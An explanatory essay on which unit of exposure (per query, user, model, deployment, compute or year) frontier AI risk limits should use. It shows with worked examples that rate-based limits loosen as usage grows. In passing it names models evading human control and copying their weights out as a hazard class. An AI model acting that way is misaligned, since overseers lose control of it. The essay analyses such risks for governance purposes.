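# Choosing the unit of exposure for frontier AI risk limits

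## What a risk limit measures and what it is divided by

A risk limit is a stated maximum for the probability of a defined harm, or for its probability and severity together. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, ships and rockets have long used such limits. Researchers and governments now discuss them for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. The harms at issue are catastrophic, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon built with a model's help, or billions of dollars of damage from a cyberattack on a power grid.

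Numerical limits of this kind are usually stated per unit of activity. American aviation guidance allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and nuclear regulators count in reactor-years. Exposure is the amount of activity during which a harm could occur, and the unit of exposure is whatever follows the word "per". Changing the unit changes the number. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which proposes applying risk management from older industries to AI, restates the aviation figure as one catastrophe per 114,155 plane-years. The limit is the same because a plane-year is a year of continuous flight, which is always 8,760 hours.

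AI has few fixed ratios like that one. The number of queries a company's models answer in a year can multiply while the number of models stays the same. A rate-based limit, which is set per unit of activity, lets total risk rise as activity grows, while an annual cap fixes the total for a calendar year. A limit per query and a limit per year may therefore permit the same total risk today and very different totals two years from now.

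### Risk limits, capability thresholds and compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives expected harm. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths have the same expected harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that a regulator who looks only at expected harm may classify an extreme but improbable harm as minimal risk. A limit on catastrophe can avoid this problem by fixing a severity, such as a thousand deaths, and limiting the probability of reaching it.

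Most of the thresholds now in use for AI are compute thresholds or capability thresholds, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish from risk limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A compute threshold is an amount of computation spent on training a model. The AI Act, for example, presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. A capability threshold is an ability, such as automating a cyberattack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target, that a developer promises to meet with stronger safeguards.

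Training compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm, so Koessler and colleagues would use it as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Capabilities are a better proxy, and developers can test for them. Risk estimates address harm directly but are still unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association, gives much the same reasons why capability thresholds are popular. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

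Applying a compute or capability threshold doesn't require a unit of exposure. A model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations exceeds the European compute threshold whether ten people use it or a billion do. But the choice of unit matters when developers have to explain why a threshold is set where it is. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting capability thresholds in three steps: define a risk limit, model the pathways from an AI system to the harm, and find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The pathways depend on how many people are able and willing to misuse the system, which depends in turn on how widely the developer has released it.

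Even careful authors leave the unit of exposure out of their examples. The abstract of Koessler and colleagues' paper gives an example limit under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. This limit specifies a harm, a probability and a baseline, but no period or amount of use, which the paper discusses only later. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a similar template. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this template, which lists a range of percentages beside a range of damage in euros, again without a unit of exposure.

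### Six units and three kinds of hazard

Six units are candidates for AI. A limit per model counts each trained model once, however it is used. A limit per deployment counts each case in which a developer makes one model available in one setting with one set of safeguards. This includes use inside the company. The newest systems often run there first, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how decisions are made there. A limit per query counts each request and its response. A limit per user counts the people or organisations with access. A limit per unit of compute counts the computation that models use as they work. A related unit is the agent-hour, which is one hour of operation by one AI agent on a task. A limit per calendar year covers everything that happens in that year.

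The appropriate unit depends partly on how the harm happens. In misuse, a person causes the harm with the model's help, as in cybercrime or the development of a biological weapon. In harmful action by the model itself, the model evades human control and does damage on its own, even if no person intends it. In theft, someone copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief can take them from a server without querying the model, and can then run it without the developer's safeguards.

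Developers defend against these hazards by different means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's rating of twelve companies' published safety policies, groups the defences into deployment measures against misuse, assurance processes against loss of control, and containment measures against theft. The categories overlap somewhat, since containment also has to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. Assurance processes were the least developed of the three, with a median score of 6 percent.

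### Which event the probability belongs to

A probability is meaningless unless the event is defined. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast. A 40 percent chance of rain may mean that it rained at some point on 40 percent of similar days in the past. It may also mean a 40 percent chance of rain at any given moment of the day, which makes some rain by evening nearly certain. Or it may mean that rain is certain and the forecaster expects it to fall on 40 percent of the region.

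The same thing happens with AI. The probability that a given interaction causes harm is usually low, but the probability that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over all the users and months. As an invented example, suppose each interaction has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a certain harm, independently of the rest. Over a billion interactions, the chance that the harm happens at least once is about 63 percent. A company could truthfully publish either figure for the same system.

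This tempts companies into what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", where they pick whichever interpretation puts their system in a lower risk class. The AI Act leaves much of the assessment to the companies, and Gasiola and colleagues say no official document has yet set a method of calculation. They also describe a cruder version, in which a company estimates probabilities only from observed frequencies. The company then puts the risk of any harm it has never observed at zero, which gives it a reason to collect less data. They argue from incentives and do not document a case of risk hacking, but they propose requiring estimates under several interpretations at once.

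That works for estimates, since one set of data can yield several of them. But a system may pass a limit under one definition of the event and fail it under another, so whoever sets the limit has to choose the definition beforehand. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue for risk limits in general because a company with a finished model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable, and a limit fixed in advance leaves it less room to do so.

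The definition also has to settle what counts as caused by AI. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting from the legal test of whether the harm would have occurred without the model, and perhaps counting only direct effects, which would include an attack by a malicious user but not the lost income of a displaced worker. For harms that already exist without AI, such as cybercrime, they would usually limit the increase that the model causes. They want that increase measured in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more deaths from sharks. The baseline for the increase is unsettled. If every company uses its competitors' models as the baseline, each can call its own addition small while the total increase becomes large.

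### The period a limit covers

Koessler and colleagues state that, all else equal, the shorter the period in which a harm could materialise, the lower the limit should be, because a short period holds a smaller share of the overall risk. Longer periods cover more of the risk but are harder to assess.

The same reasoning applies to the range of harms that a limit covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The permitted total hardly changed, even though the new limit is more than three times each old one, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

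For AI, Koessler and colleagues tentatively propose twelve months, for the practical reason that this may suit the yearly business cycle. They acknowledge that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a harm that began with a model's help might fall outside that period. They also think the limit may need to apply worldwide, since companies sell their services everywhere and a cyberattack can hit any connected system.

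Koessler and colleagues write mainly about single decisions, such as whether to release a model, and their twelve months is the time allowed for harm to occur. On this reading, a developer that releases six models in a year could use up the permitted risk six times, whereas under an annual cap the six releases would share one allowance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* comes closer to an annual cap. Its preferred form of tolerance is "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year", and it treats tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems.

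It also matters whose activity the limit covers. In its summary of a 2025 meeting on risk tiers, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) observes that researchers tend to study one company at a time, while "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively". Ten developers that each keep to a 1 percent annual cap could together impose a risk of nearly 10 percent a year.

### How rare numerical limits are

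At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve resulting policies against 65 criteria, many of them from aviation and nuclear power, and found that no company stated its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability.

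Some AI companies specified a severity of harm but no probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For certain kinds of misuse, xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also define catastrophic risk by severity, with no numerical probability. Their threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

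The companies do publish other numbers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the nonprofit's regular grading of AI companies, xAI set a target of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons. This is a rate per query, but it measures the model's behaviour rather than harm. To turn it into a risk limit, one would also need to know how many such queries arrive and how often an answer leads to an attack.

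SaferAI rated companies on what they put in writing, which may be better or worse than what they do, and its rating predates the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reported that acceptance criteria for frontier AI still mostly took the form of capability thresholds, and they found little research on how to measure the risks. They also reported that companies tend to judge each risk separately and seldom explain how the risks combine into a total. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, the Future of Life Institute says that newly updated policies "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds" and advises Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

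There are good reasons for the gap. Few incidents exist from which to estimate risk. The relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A binding limit would also reward whoever produced the lowest risk estimate. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues wanted risk limits to inform decisions about AI for now, but not determine them. They also observed that a company accepts some level of risk with every release, whether or not it specifies that level.

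In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the expected harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempted attacks per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. Because attempts are counted per year, the result is an annual figure. For cybercrime, they anchor the calculation to an outside estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but the success rates and attack volumes are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support a number.

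## The same limit in six units as usage grows

Converting a risk limit from one unit of exposure to another takes much the same multiplication that Anterola and colleagues use to estimate harm from misuse. The result is accurate when the total risk is small and the outcomes of separate queries or deployments are independent.

### The conversion formula

Suppose a company's models answer N queries a year, and each query has the same probability p of leading to a catastrophe. A given query then passes without catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent, all N of them pass safely with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The chance R of at least one catastrophe during the year is what remains:

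R = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

For small risks, R is almost exactly N times p. A million queries that each carry a risk of one in ten billion give an Np of 1 in 10,000, and the true probability is only 0.005 percent lower. The approximation gets worse as the risk grows. At an Np of 0.1 the true probability is 9.5 percent, and at an Np of 1 it is 63 percent, as in the earlier example with a billion interactions. Np is the expected number of catastrophes, so unlike a probability it can exceed 1.

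Solving the formula for p converts an annual limit R into a limit per query of 1 − (1 − R)<sup>1/N</sup>, or roughly R divided by N. Converting between two units of activity requires only the ratio between them. For example, multiplying a limit per query by the number of queries an average user sends in a year gives a limit per user.

The probability p doesn't have to be the same for every query. It can be an average across queries, as long as that average stays the same as usage grows. The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because every copy of a model shares the same flaws. Without independence, Np is still an upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe, but the true chance may be far lower.

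### An invented developer in two successive years

This reference case uses an invented developer and round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. In year one the developer releases 4 models and runs 10 deployments, including a public chatbot, an interface for other companies' software and a coding tool for its own staff. A billion people send a trillion queries (10<sup>12</sup>), and the compute used to answer them is indexed to 1. A regulator limits the risk of one defined catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 for the year.

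In year two the developer releases 6 models and runs 30 deployments. It has 2 billion users, who send 10<sup>13</sup> queries, and its compute index is 5.

Dividing the limit by each year-one quantity gives six limits that permit the same total risk in that year. One in 10,000 spread over 4 models is 2.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per model, or 1 in 40,000. Spread over a trillion queries, it is 10<sup>-16</sup> per query. The table gives the total risk each limit permits in year two if the regulator leaves the limit unchanged. The last column gives the limit per unit that would keep the total at 1 in 10,000.

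| Unit | Year-one activity | Year-one limit per unit | Year-two activity | Year-two risk permitted, in ten-thousandths | Year-two limit per unit under an annual cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1 | 10<sup>-4</sup> | 1 | 1 | 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| Model | 4 | 2.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 6 | 1.5 | 1.7 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| User | 1 billion | 10<sup>-13</sup> | 2 billion | 2 | 5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> |
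| Deployment | 10 | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 30 | 3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Compute (index) | 1 | 10<sup>-4</sup> | 5 | 5 | 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Query | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>-16</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10 | 10<sup>-17</sup> |

After one year, the limit per query permits ten times as much risk as the annual cap, although neither limit has changed. Each total is 1 in 10,000 multiplied by the unit's growth factor, so the order of the rows depends on this developer's pattern of growth. If a company doubled its users without adding deployments, the limit per deployment would be stricter than the limit per user.

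If every quantity kept growing at the same pace, the limit per model would permit about a 0.05 percent chance of catastrophe in year five. The limit per query would permit a 1 percent chance in year three, 9.5 percent in year four and 63 percent in year five. This extrapolation is extreme because by year five the developer would be answering more than 3,000 queries a day for every person alive, and AI agents would have to send most of them. Even so, a limit that looks negligible per query can allow a more than even chance of catastrophe if usage grows enough.

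Under an annual cap, by contrast, the total permitted risk stays at 1 in 10,000 when usage grows tenfold, so the permitted risk per query falls from 10<sup>-16</sup> to 10<sup>-17</sup>. The developer has to make the average query ten times safer within a year or answer fewer queries.

Most real cases would probably fall in between. Suppose the developer is exactly at the limit in year one and then improves its safeguards, so that the average query in year two carries 60 percent less risk. Its total risk is now 4 in 10,000. It complies with the limit per query, which permits 10 in 10,000, and with the limit per unit of compute, which permits 5 in 10,000, but it exceeds the other four.

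### How fast the real units grow

Companies publish some of these quantities, and the pattern is roughly that of the reference case. Figures a year apart are available for tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that customers' direct use of its models was 7 billion tokens a minute. A year later the figure was nearly 32 billion, about four and a half times as high, as Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Growth may have slowed slightly, since the latest quarter's increase of 40 percent would compound to 3.8 times over a year.

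Tokens are a rough stand-in for the compute used to run models, although compute per token varies with model size and design. If the average query and its response totaled a thousand tokens, 32 billion tokens a minute would be about 17 trillion queries a year. The invented developer's 10 trillion queries in year two is therefore a plausible order of magnitude for one large company.

The number of users has grown much more slowly. Over the same twelve months, Google's Gemini app went from 650 million monthly users to a billion, an increase of just over half. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. That is a third more in under a year, but the growth was uneven. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview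 with one of the company's product leads, 200 million of those users arrived in two months.

The figure also depends on who counts as a user. DoNews reported that ChatGPT had over 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users in February. By December it had more than 100 million paying users in total. Paying users grew by roughly 70 percent, about twice as fast as weekly users.

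Queries tend to grow faster than users because each person sends more of them over time. OpenAI reported in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that the longer people on its individual plans have ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the broader the range of tasks they use it for. Alphabet reported that Gemini app queries tripled in one quarter of 2025. The invented developer's tenfold growth in a year requires multiplying by only 1.8 each quarter, though one exceptional quarter is weak evidence for a whole year.

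Growth in the number of models or deployments is harder to establish because it depends on what counts as a model or a deployment. ClawBeat mentions two OpenAI voice models, GPT Live 1 and GPT Live 1.1. A per-model limit would need a rule for whether the second is a new model or a revision of the first, and that rule could considerably change the number of new models counted in a year.

Based on Google's figures, a limit per Gemini user that a regulator set in October 2025 would have permitted about 1.5 times the original risk a year later. A limit per token of customers' direct use, set at the same time, would have permitted about 4.5 times the original risk.

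### How a denominator can reverse a trend

The choice of denominator can also determine whether an industry appears to be getting safer or more dangerous. Between 1950 and 1970, fatal accidents in American coal mines became much rarer per ton of coal but more common per miner (Crouch and Wilson, *Risk/Benefit Analysis*, 1982; retold in Slovic, *The Risk Game*, 1997).

Laird reports in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health* that accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell from 1.15 to 0.42, with an interruption in 1968, while yearly deaths per thousand miners rose from 1.33 to 1.81, or from about 1 in 750 miners to about 1 in 550. The two rates moved in opposite directions because mechanisation let mines produce more coal with far fewer people. The daily workforce shrank from 483,000 to 144,000 while output grew from 516 million to 603 million tons, so each remaining miner produced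 about four times as much coal. The 63 percent fall in deaths per ton was too small to offset that increase.

The risk per employee rose 36 percent on Laird's figures, though Slovic describes the mines as only "marginally riskier" by that measure. Multiplying the rates by their denominators gives a third measure, total deaths, which fell from roughly 600 a year to roughly 250. The mines would therefore have looked safer under either a limit per ton or an annual cap on deaths, even though the job became more dangerous over those two decades.

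The hypothetical AI developer could see a similar reversal. Its average user sends 1,000 queries in year one and 5,000 in year two. If the risk per query falls by 60 percent, the risk per user still doubles. The risk per unit of compute falls by 20 percent, while the risk per model rises by a factor of about 2.7.

Miners, however, bear the danger themselves, whereas users of an AI model mostly endanger other people. Someone who might die in a pandemic or a long power cut has no particular reason to care about the risk per user. For that person, the nearest equivalent of the miners' death rate is the total annual risk.

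Crouch and Wilson thought a good analyst should present both measures and let the decision-maker choose. They considered deaths per ton the better measure for the country as a whole, on the premise that it needs a certain amount of coal, and thought deaths per employee might matter more to a labour leader. If the country needs a fixed amount of coal, deaths per ton determine how many miners die. The world doesn't need a fixed number of AI queries, so the total risk could be almost any size even if the risk per query falls.

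Laird objects to Crouch and Wilson's advice for other reasons. Risk assessment does not ensure that an analyst will think of every relevant measure, so the decision-maker may never see the one that matters. Laird also argues that their wording makes the aggregate look like the public interest and the miners' danger look like a special interest. Treating the distribution of risk as secondary is a moral judgement, which Laird traces to cost-benefit analysis, which seeks the greatest total benefit.

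Regulators can partly address this problem by adding limits for particular groups. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. They also observe that any criterion for acceptable risk may reflect an ethical viewpoint, and that people who set such criteria rarely state their viewpoint.

### Choosing the flattering unit

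Coal had two obvious denominators, but many industries have more. *The Risk Game* lists nine ways of expressing the risk of death. They include deaths per million people in the population, per million people within a certain distance of the source, per facility, per ton of chemical produced and per million dollars of product. Two others are deaths per ton of a toxic substance that escapes into the air and deaths per ton that people absorb.

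These measures would quickly diverge at a single chemical plant. If the plant doubled its output without releasing more of the toxic substance, deaths per ton and deaths per million dollars of product would both halve, while deaths per facility would stay the same. If the price of the product then doubled, deaths per million dollars would halve again, even though the same number of people were dying.

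The measure of harm is also a choice. Loss of life expectancy gives more weight to the deaths of young people than a simple count of deaths does. Slovic regards both choices as value judgements, including the choice to treat all deaths as equal.

Equivalent figures can lead people to different decisions. Slovic cites an experiment by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky in which people chose between surgery and radiation for an imaginary case of lung cancer. One group saw the chances of surviving, such as 68 percent one year after surgery. Another group saw the same data as chances of dying, in this case 32 percent. In the first group 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent in the second, and the effect was as strong for physicians as for laypeople. The experiment changed how an outcome was described but kept the same denominator, so it is only indirect evidence about units of exposure.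 But it suggests that a regulator might react differently to 1 in 10,000 per year and 10<sup>-16</sup> per query, even in a year when the two limits are identical.

Slovic concludes that whoever controls the definition of risk controls which solution looks rational, and he calls defining risk "an exercise in power." The EU's AI Act imposes mandatory requirements on high-risk systems and none on minimal-risk systems. Gasiola and colleagues explain that, in certain listed areas, a company can remove its own system from the high-risk class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk.

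Gasiola and colleagues warn about risk hacking in this setting, and the choice of unit is an easy way to do it. They give social media as an example of accumulating harm. Each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, so the risk per post looks small, but the total effect may be large. They also describe choosing between the upper and lower ends of an uncertain estimate. A company that wanted to look safe could take the lower end and divide it by its fastest-growing unit. The hypothetical developer could announce that its risk per query had fallen by 60 percent without mentioning that its total risk had quadrupled.

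An outsider who knew how many queries, users, deployments and models a company had could convert a figure in the company's preferred unit into any of the others. The numbers companies announce for investors and the press are poorly suited to this. OpenAI reports weekly users and Alphabet reports monthly users, and the token count Alphabet gave in 2025 covers direct use by its customers but not the Gemini app.

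## When risk does not rise in proportion to use

The conversions in the reference case hold only if the average risk per query stays the same as the number of queries grows. Doubling the queries then doubles the risk, and a known rate can be used to predict next year's total. If harm grows more slowly or more quickly than use, the rate changes with the amount of use, even though nobody has made the technology safer or more dangerous. A rate-based limit then loosens or tightens as the company grows.

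### Why a busier road can look safer

Road engineers know this problem from the accident rate, the number of accidents divided by the amount of traffic. Its main purpose is to compare busy and quiet roads fairly. In *On exposure and accident rate*, the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer argues that accidents and traffic rarely have a straight-line relationship, so the same road has different accident rates at different levels of traffic. Engineers call the curve that relates the two a safety performance function, and Hauer considers knowing it as important as knowing the exposure.

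The *Highway Safety Manual* (2009), a reference work for American engineers, gives a theoretical example. New development along a quiet two-lane country road triples the traffic, and the number of crashes a year doubles. The crash rate falls by a third even though the road itself hasn't changed, so an analyst who looked only at the rate might wrongly conclude that the development had made the road safer.

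Crash rates can still be useful for comparing similar roads with similar traffic, according to *Measuring Safety*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). They can mislead when traffic on a road increases. Holding a fast-growing AI company to a fixed rate is similar to judging a single road by its crash rate while its traffic grows rapidly.

Harm can rise more slowly or more quickly than use. Researchers speak of "safety in numbers" when doubling traffic less than doubles accidents, and of "hazard in numbers" when it more than doubles them. *Can a safety-in-numbers effect and a hazard-in-numbers effect co-exist in the same data?* concludes that they can. An AI company might face one hazard that levels off as use grows and another that accelerates. The two could happen to offset each other for a while, keeping the overall rate of harm per unit of use steady.

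### Independent misuse attempts

Risk is most nearly proportional to use when harm comes from many separate attempts, each with a small chance of success. If attackers make twice as many attempts to get a model's help with a weapon, the yearly risk almost exactly doubles. The chance of success can vary between attempts, as it does in the formula for aggregate risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

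The risk here is proportional to the number of attempts, so the number of queries is a good substitute only while attempts make up a constant share of queries. In the reference case, users double and queries increase tenfold. If the number of attackers also doubles and each makes as many attempts as before, the risk doubles while the risk per query falls by 80 percent. Most of the extra queries would come from people and agents doing harmless work.

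Attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes. Attackers learn from refusals and share the methods that work, so one success can make thousands of later attempts more likely to succeed. Jones and colleagues' misuse tests leave this out because they simulate attackers who don't adapt. Dependence between attempts can also reduce the risk that later ones add. Someone without a laboratory or the skill to use one may fail every time for the same reason, so their hundredth attempt adds almost nothing to the risk.

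### A hidden flaw in the model

A defect in the model is a more serious breach of independence, because every query goes to the same model. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a hidden flaw. If it has the flaw, each query has a 1 in 10 billion chance of triggering a catastrophe. If it doesn't, no number of queries will trigger one. Let f be the probability that the flaw is present and q the chance that a query triggers it. The risk of at least one catastrophe in N queries is then:

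R = f × (1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>)

The part in brackets is the formula for independent trials. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the total risk approaches f and goes no higher. The last column of the table shows the error from treating the queries as independent, each with an average risk of f times q, or 10<sup>-13</sup>.

| Queries in the year | Chance of a trigger if the flaw is present | Yearly risk | Yearly risk divided by queries | Yearly risk if queries were independent |
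|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>9</sup> | 9.5% | 9.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 9.5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> | 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 63% | 6.3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>-14</sup> | 10<sup>-3</sup> |
| 10<sup>11</sup> | Over 99.99% | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-14</sup> | 1% |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | Almost 100% | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-15</sup> | 9.5% |
| 10<sup>13</sup> | Almost 100% | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-16</sup> | 63% |

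As yearly queries rise from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup>, the risk per query falls tenfold and the yearly risk stays the same. If the invented developer ran all its queries through one such model, under the regulator's limit of 10<sup>-16</sup> per query, its risk per query would be ten times the limit in year one. It would meet the limit in year two only because it had answered more queries. Its total risk would be ten times the annual cap of 1 in 10,000 in both years.

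At a trillion queries a year, a flaw like this would cause a catastrophe in less than four days on average. Nearly all the risk therefore falls in the first weeks after release, and a second year with the same model adds almost none. Each new model brings a new chance of a flaw, and six models with independent chances would carry a combined risk of about 0.6 percent. The model is therefore the natural unit of exposure for this hazard.

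The risk levels off only because R measures whether any catastrophe happens. A flawed model that stayed in service would cause about 100 catastrophes over 10<sup>12</sup> queries and about 1,000 over 10<sup>13</sup>. To prevent more after the first, the developer has to recognise the cause and withdraw the model, which it can't do if other people hold copies of the weights.

### What software engineers infer from failure-free use

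The hidden-flaw model comes from research on safety-critical software. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) starts from the observation that a program without faults never fails, however long it runs. So if a program has a 90 percent chance of being free of faults, it has at least a 90 percent chance of getting through any period without failing.

Suppose a system has to respond to 10,000 independent demands over its lifetime. To be 90 percent sure that the software causes no accident, its makers could show either that it fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000 or that there is a 90 percent probability it has no faults. Showing a 90 percent probability of no faults would still give them 90 percent confidence over a million demands, whereas a program that failed once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly fail at least once over that many.

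Strigini and Povyakalo expect regulators to want evidence that any software fault would rarely cause a failure, even if the software probably has no faults. A 10 percent chance that aircraft software contains a fault would probably be unacceptable if the fault caused failure on 1 percent of flights. Past operation can provide some evidence that failures would be rare.

Each failure-free demand makes it more likely that the software has no faults, but how much more depends on how often a fault would cause a failure. Since nobody knows that frequency, Strigini and Povyakalo look for the value that gives the most pessimistic prediction. A fault that causes frequent failures would already have appeared, and one that causes them extremely rarely is unlikely to cause one soon, so the worst case lies in between. In their example, a safety-critical system in a car model has an even chance of being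 fault-free. After the fleet has driven for a year without a failure, the chance of another such year is above 80 percent even in the worst case, provided the fleet stays the same size.

AI usage does not stay constant. Suppose again that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw, but the flaw's trigger rate is unknown. After a year of 10<sup>12</sup> queries without a catastrophe, the same method gives a worst-case risk of 1 in 4,000 for the next 10<sup>12</sup> queries. If the following year brings 10<sup>13</sup> queries, the worst-case risk is about 1 in 1,400, not much better than the original 1 in 1,000 despite the year of safe operation. The worst case is a flaw that triggers about once in 4 trillion queries, which the first year would probably not have revealed.

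A single failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that a fault exists. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic. Engineers would normally withdraw the product and fix it, which creates a new product with its own probability of being fault-free. A model retrained after an incident would likewise need a new assessment.

For AI, it is hard to justify any figure for the probability of a flaw. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, restricts the method to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect". Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a safety system with two components in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They presume that the conventionally engineered component contains faults, and support only a claim about its reliability. They consider a claim of perfection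 plausible for the other component because it is extremely simple and engineers have analysed it extensively. Large AI models have billions of parameters and are nowhere near that simple.

Testing can't easily fill the gap. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, notes that good safety-critical software should show no faults in final checks and no failures in use, so counting them can't reveal whether a safety standard works. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest another kind of evidence, which for an AI developer could be a series of earlier models that turned out well. But they admit that nobody can be certain a new product resembles its predecessors, and AI developers often change their training methods between models. The 1 in 1,000 is therefore purely illustrative. A different figure would change the height of the plateau, but the risk would still level off.

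Zhao and colleagues define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. A model that is harmless as a chatbot may have a flaw that matters only when the model can run code or move money. A developer can therefore raise the risk of a hidden flaw by adding deployments, without releasing a new model.

### Harms that build on one another

Risk can grow faster than use when one use makes another more dangerous. Suppose an attacker needs two separate pieces of information, and each request for one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the model's safeguards. With ten requests for each piece, the attacker has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting both. With twenty requests for each, the chance is about 4 in 10,000, so doubling the requests quadruples the risk.

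Interactions between AI agents could have a similar effect. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred agents form 4,950. If every pair had the same small chance of a damaging interaction, ten times as many agents would bring 110 times the risk. Most pairs will never interact, however, so the number that do may grow much more slowly.

The position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes harms that develop through repetition, order, memory and feedback, and calls accumulation "more than a count of small failures". A repeated answer may come to seem more credible, and a request for personal information may be more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. Details a user disclosed for separate tasks may reveal much more when combined. Institutions that rely on similar AI recommendations across many cases may entrench the same bias.

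On this account, a thousand queries from one person can be more harmful than one query from each of a thousand people. A limit per query counts the two equally. A limit per user comes closer to capturing the difference, but the average user may not represent individual users well. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with greater well-being for some, lower for others, and little or no difference for the rest. They also observe that later interactions can correct earlier mistakes, so a longer history isn't necessarily more harmful.

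The evidence so far doesn't establish that harm grows faster than use. Li and colleagues discuss a four-week study of chatbot use in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already doing badly. Li and colleagues present their mechanisms as hypotheses to test. The harms they describe, such as dependence and loss of privacy, also mostly differ from the sudden catastrophes that a numerical risk limit would usually cover, although Li and colleagues allow that accumulated effects could contribute to such a catastrophe.

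### Matching hazards to units

The table matches each of five hazards to the unit of exposure that its risk seems most likely to rise with. The matches are inferred from how each harm would happen, because too few catastrophes have occurred to test them.

| Hazard | Likely unit | What could upset the match |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated misuse attempts | Attempt, or user if a constant share of users are malicious | Attackers learn and share methods |
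| Hidden flaw | Model | New deployments expose the model to new situations |
| Ordinary mistakes by AI agents | Agent-hour | Copies of a model make the same mistake at once |
| Theft of model weights | Calendar year, for each model worth stealing | Wider use puts copies on more servers |
| Accumulative harm | User, taking account of the whole history of use | Users respond differently |

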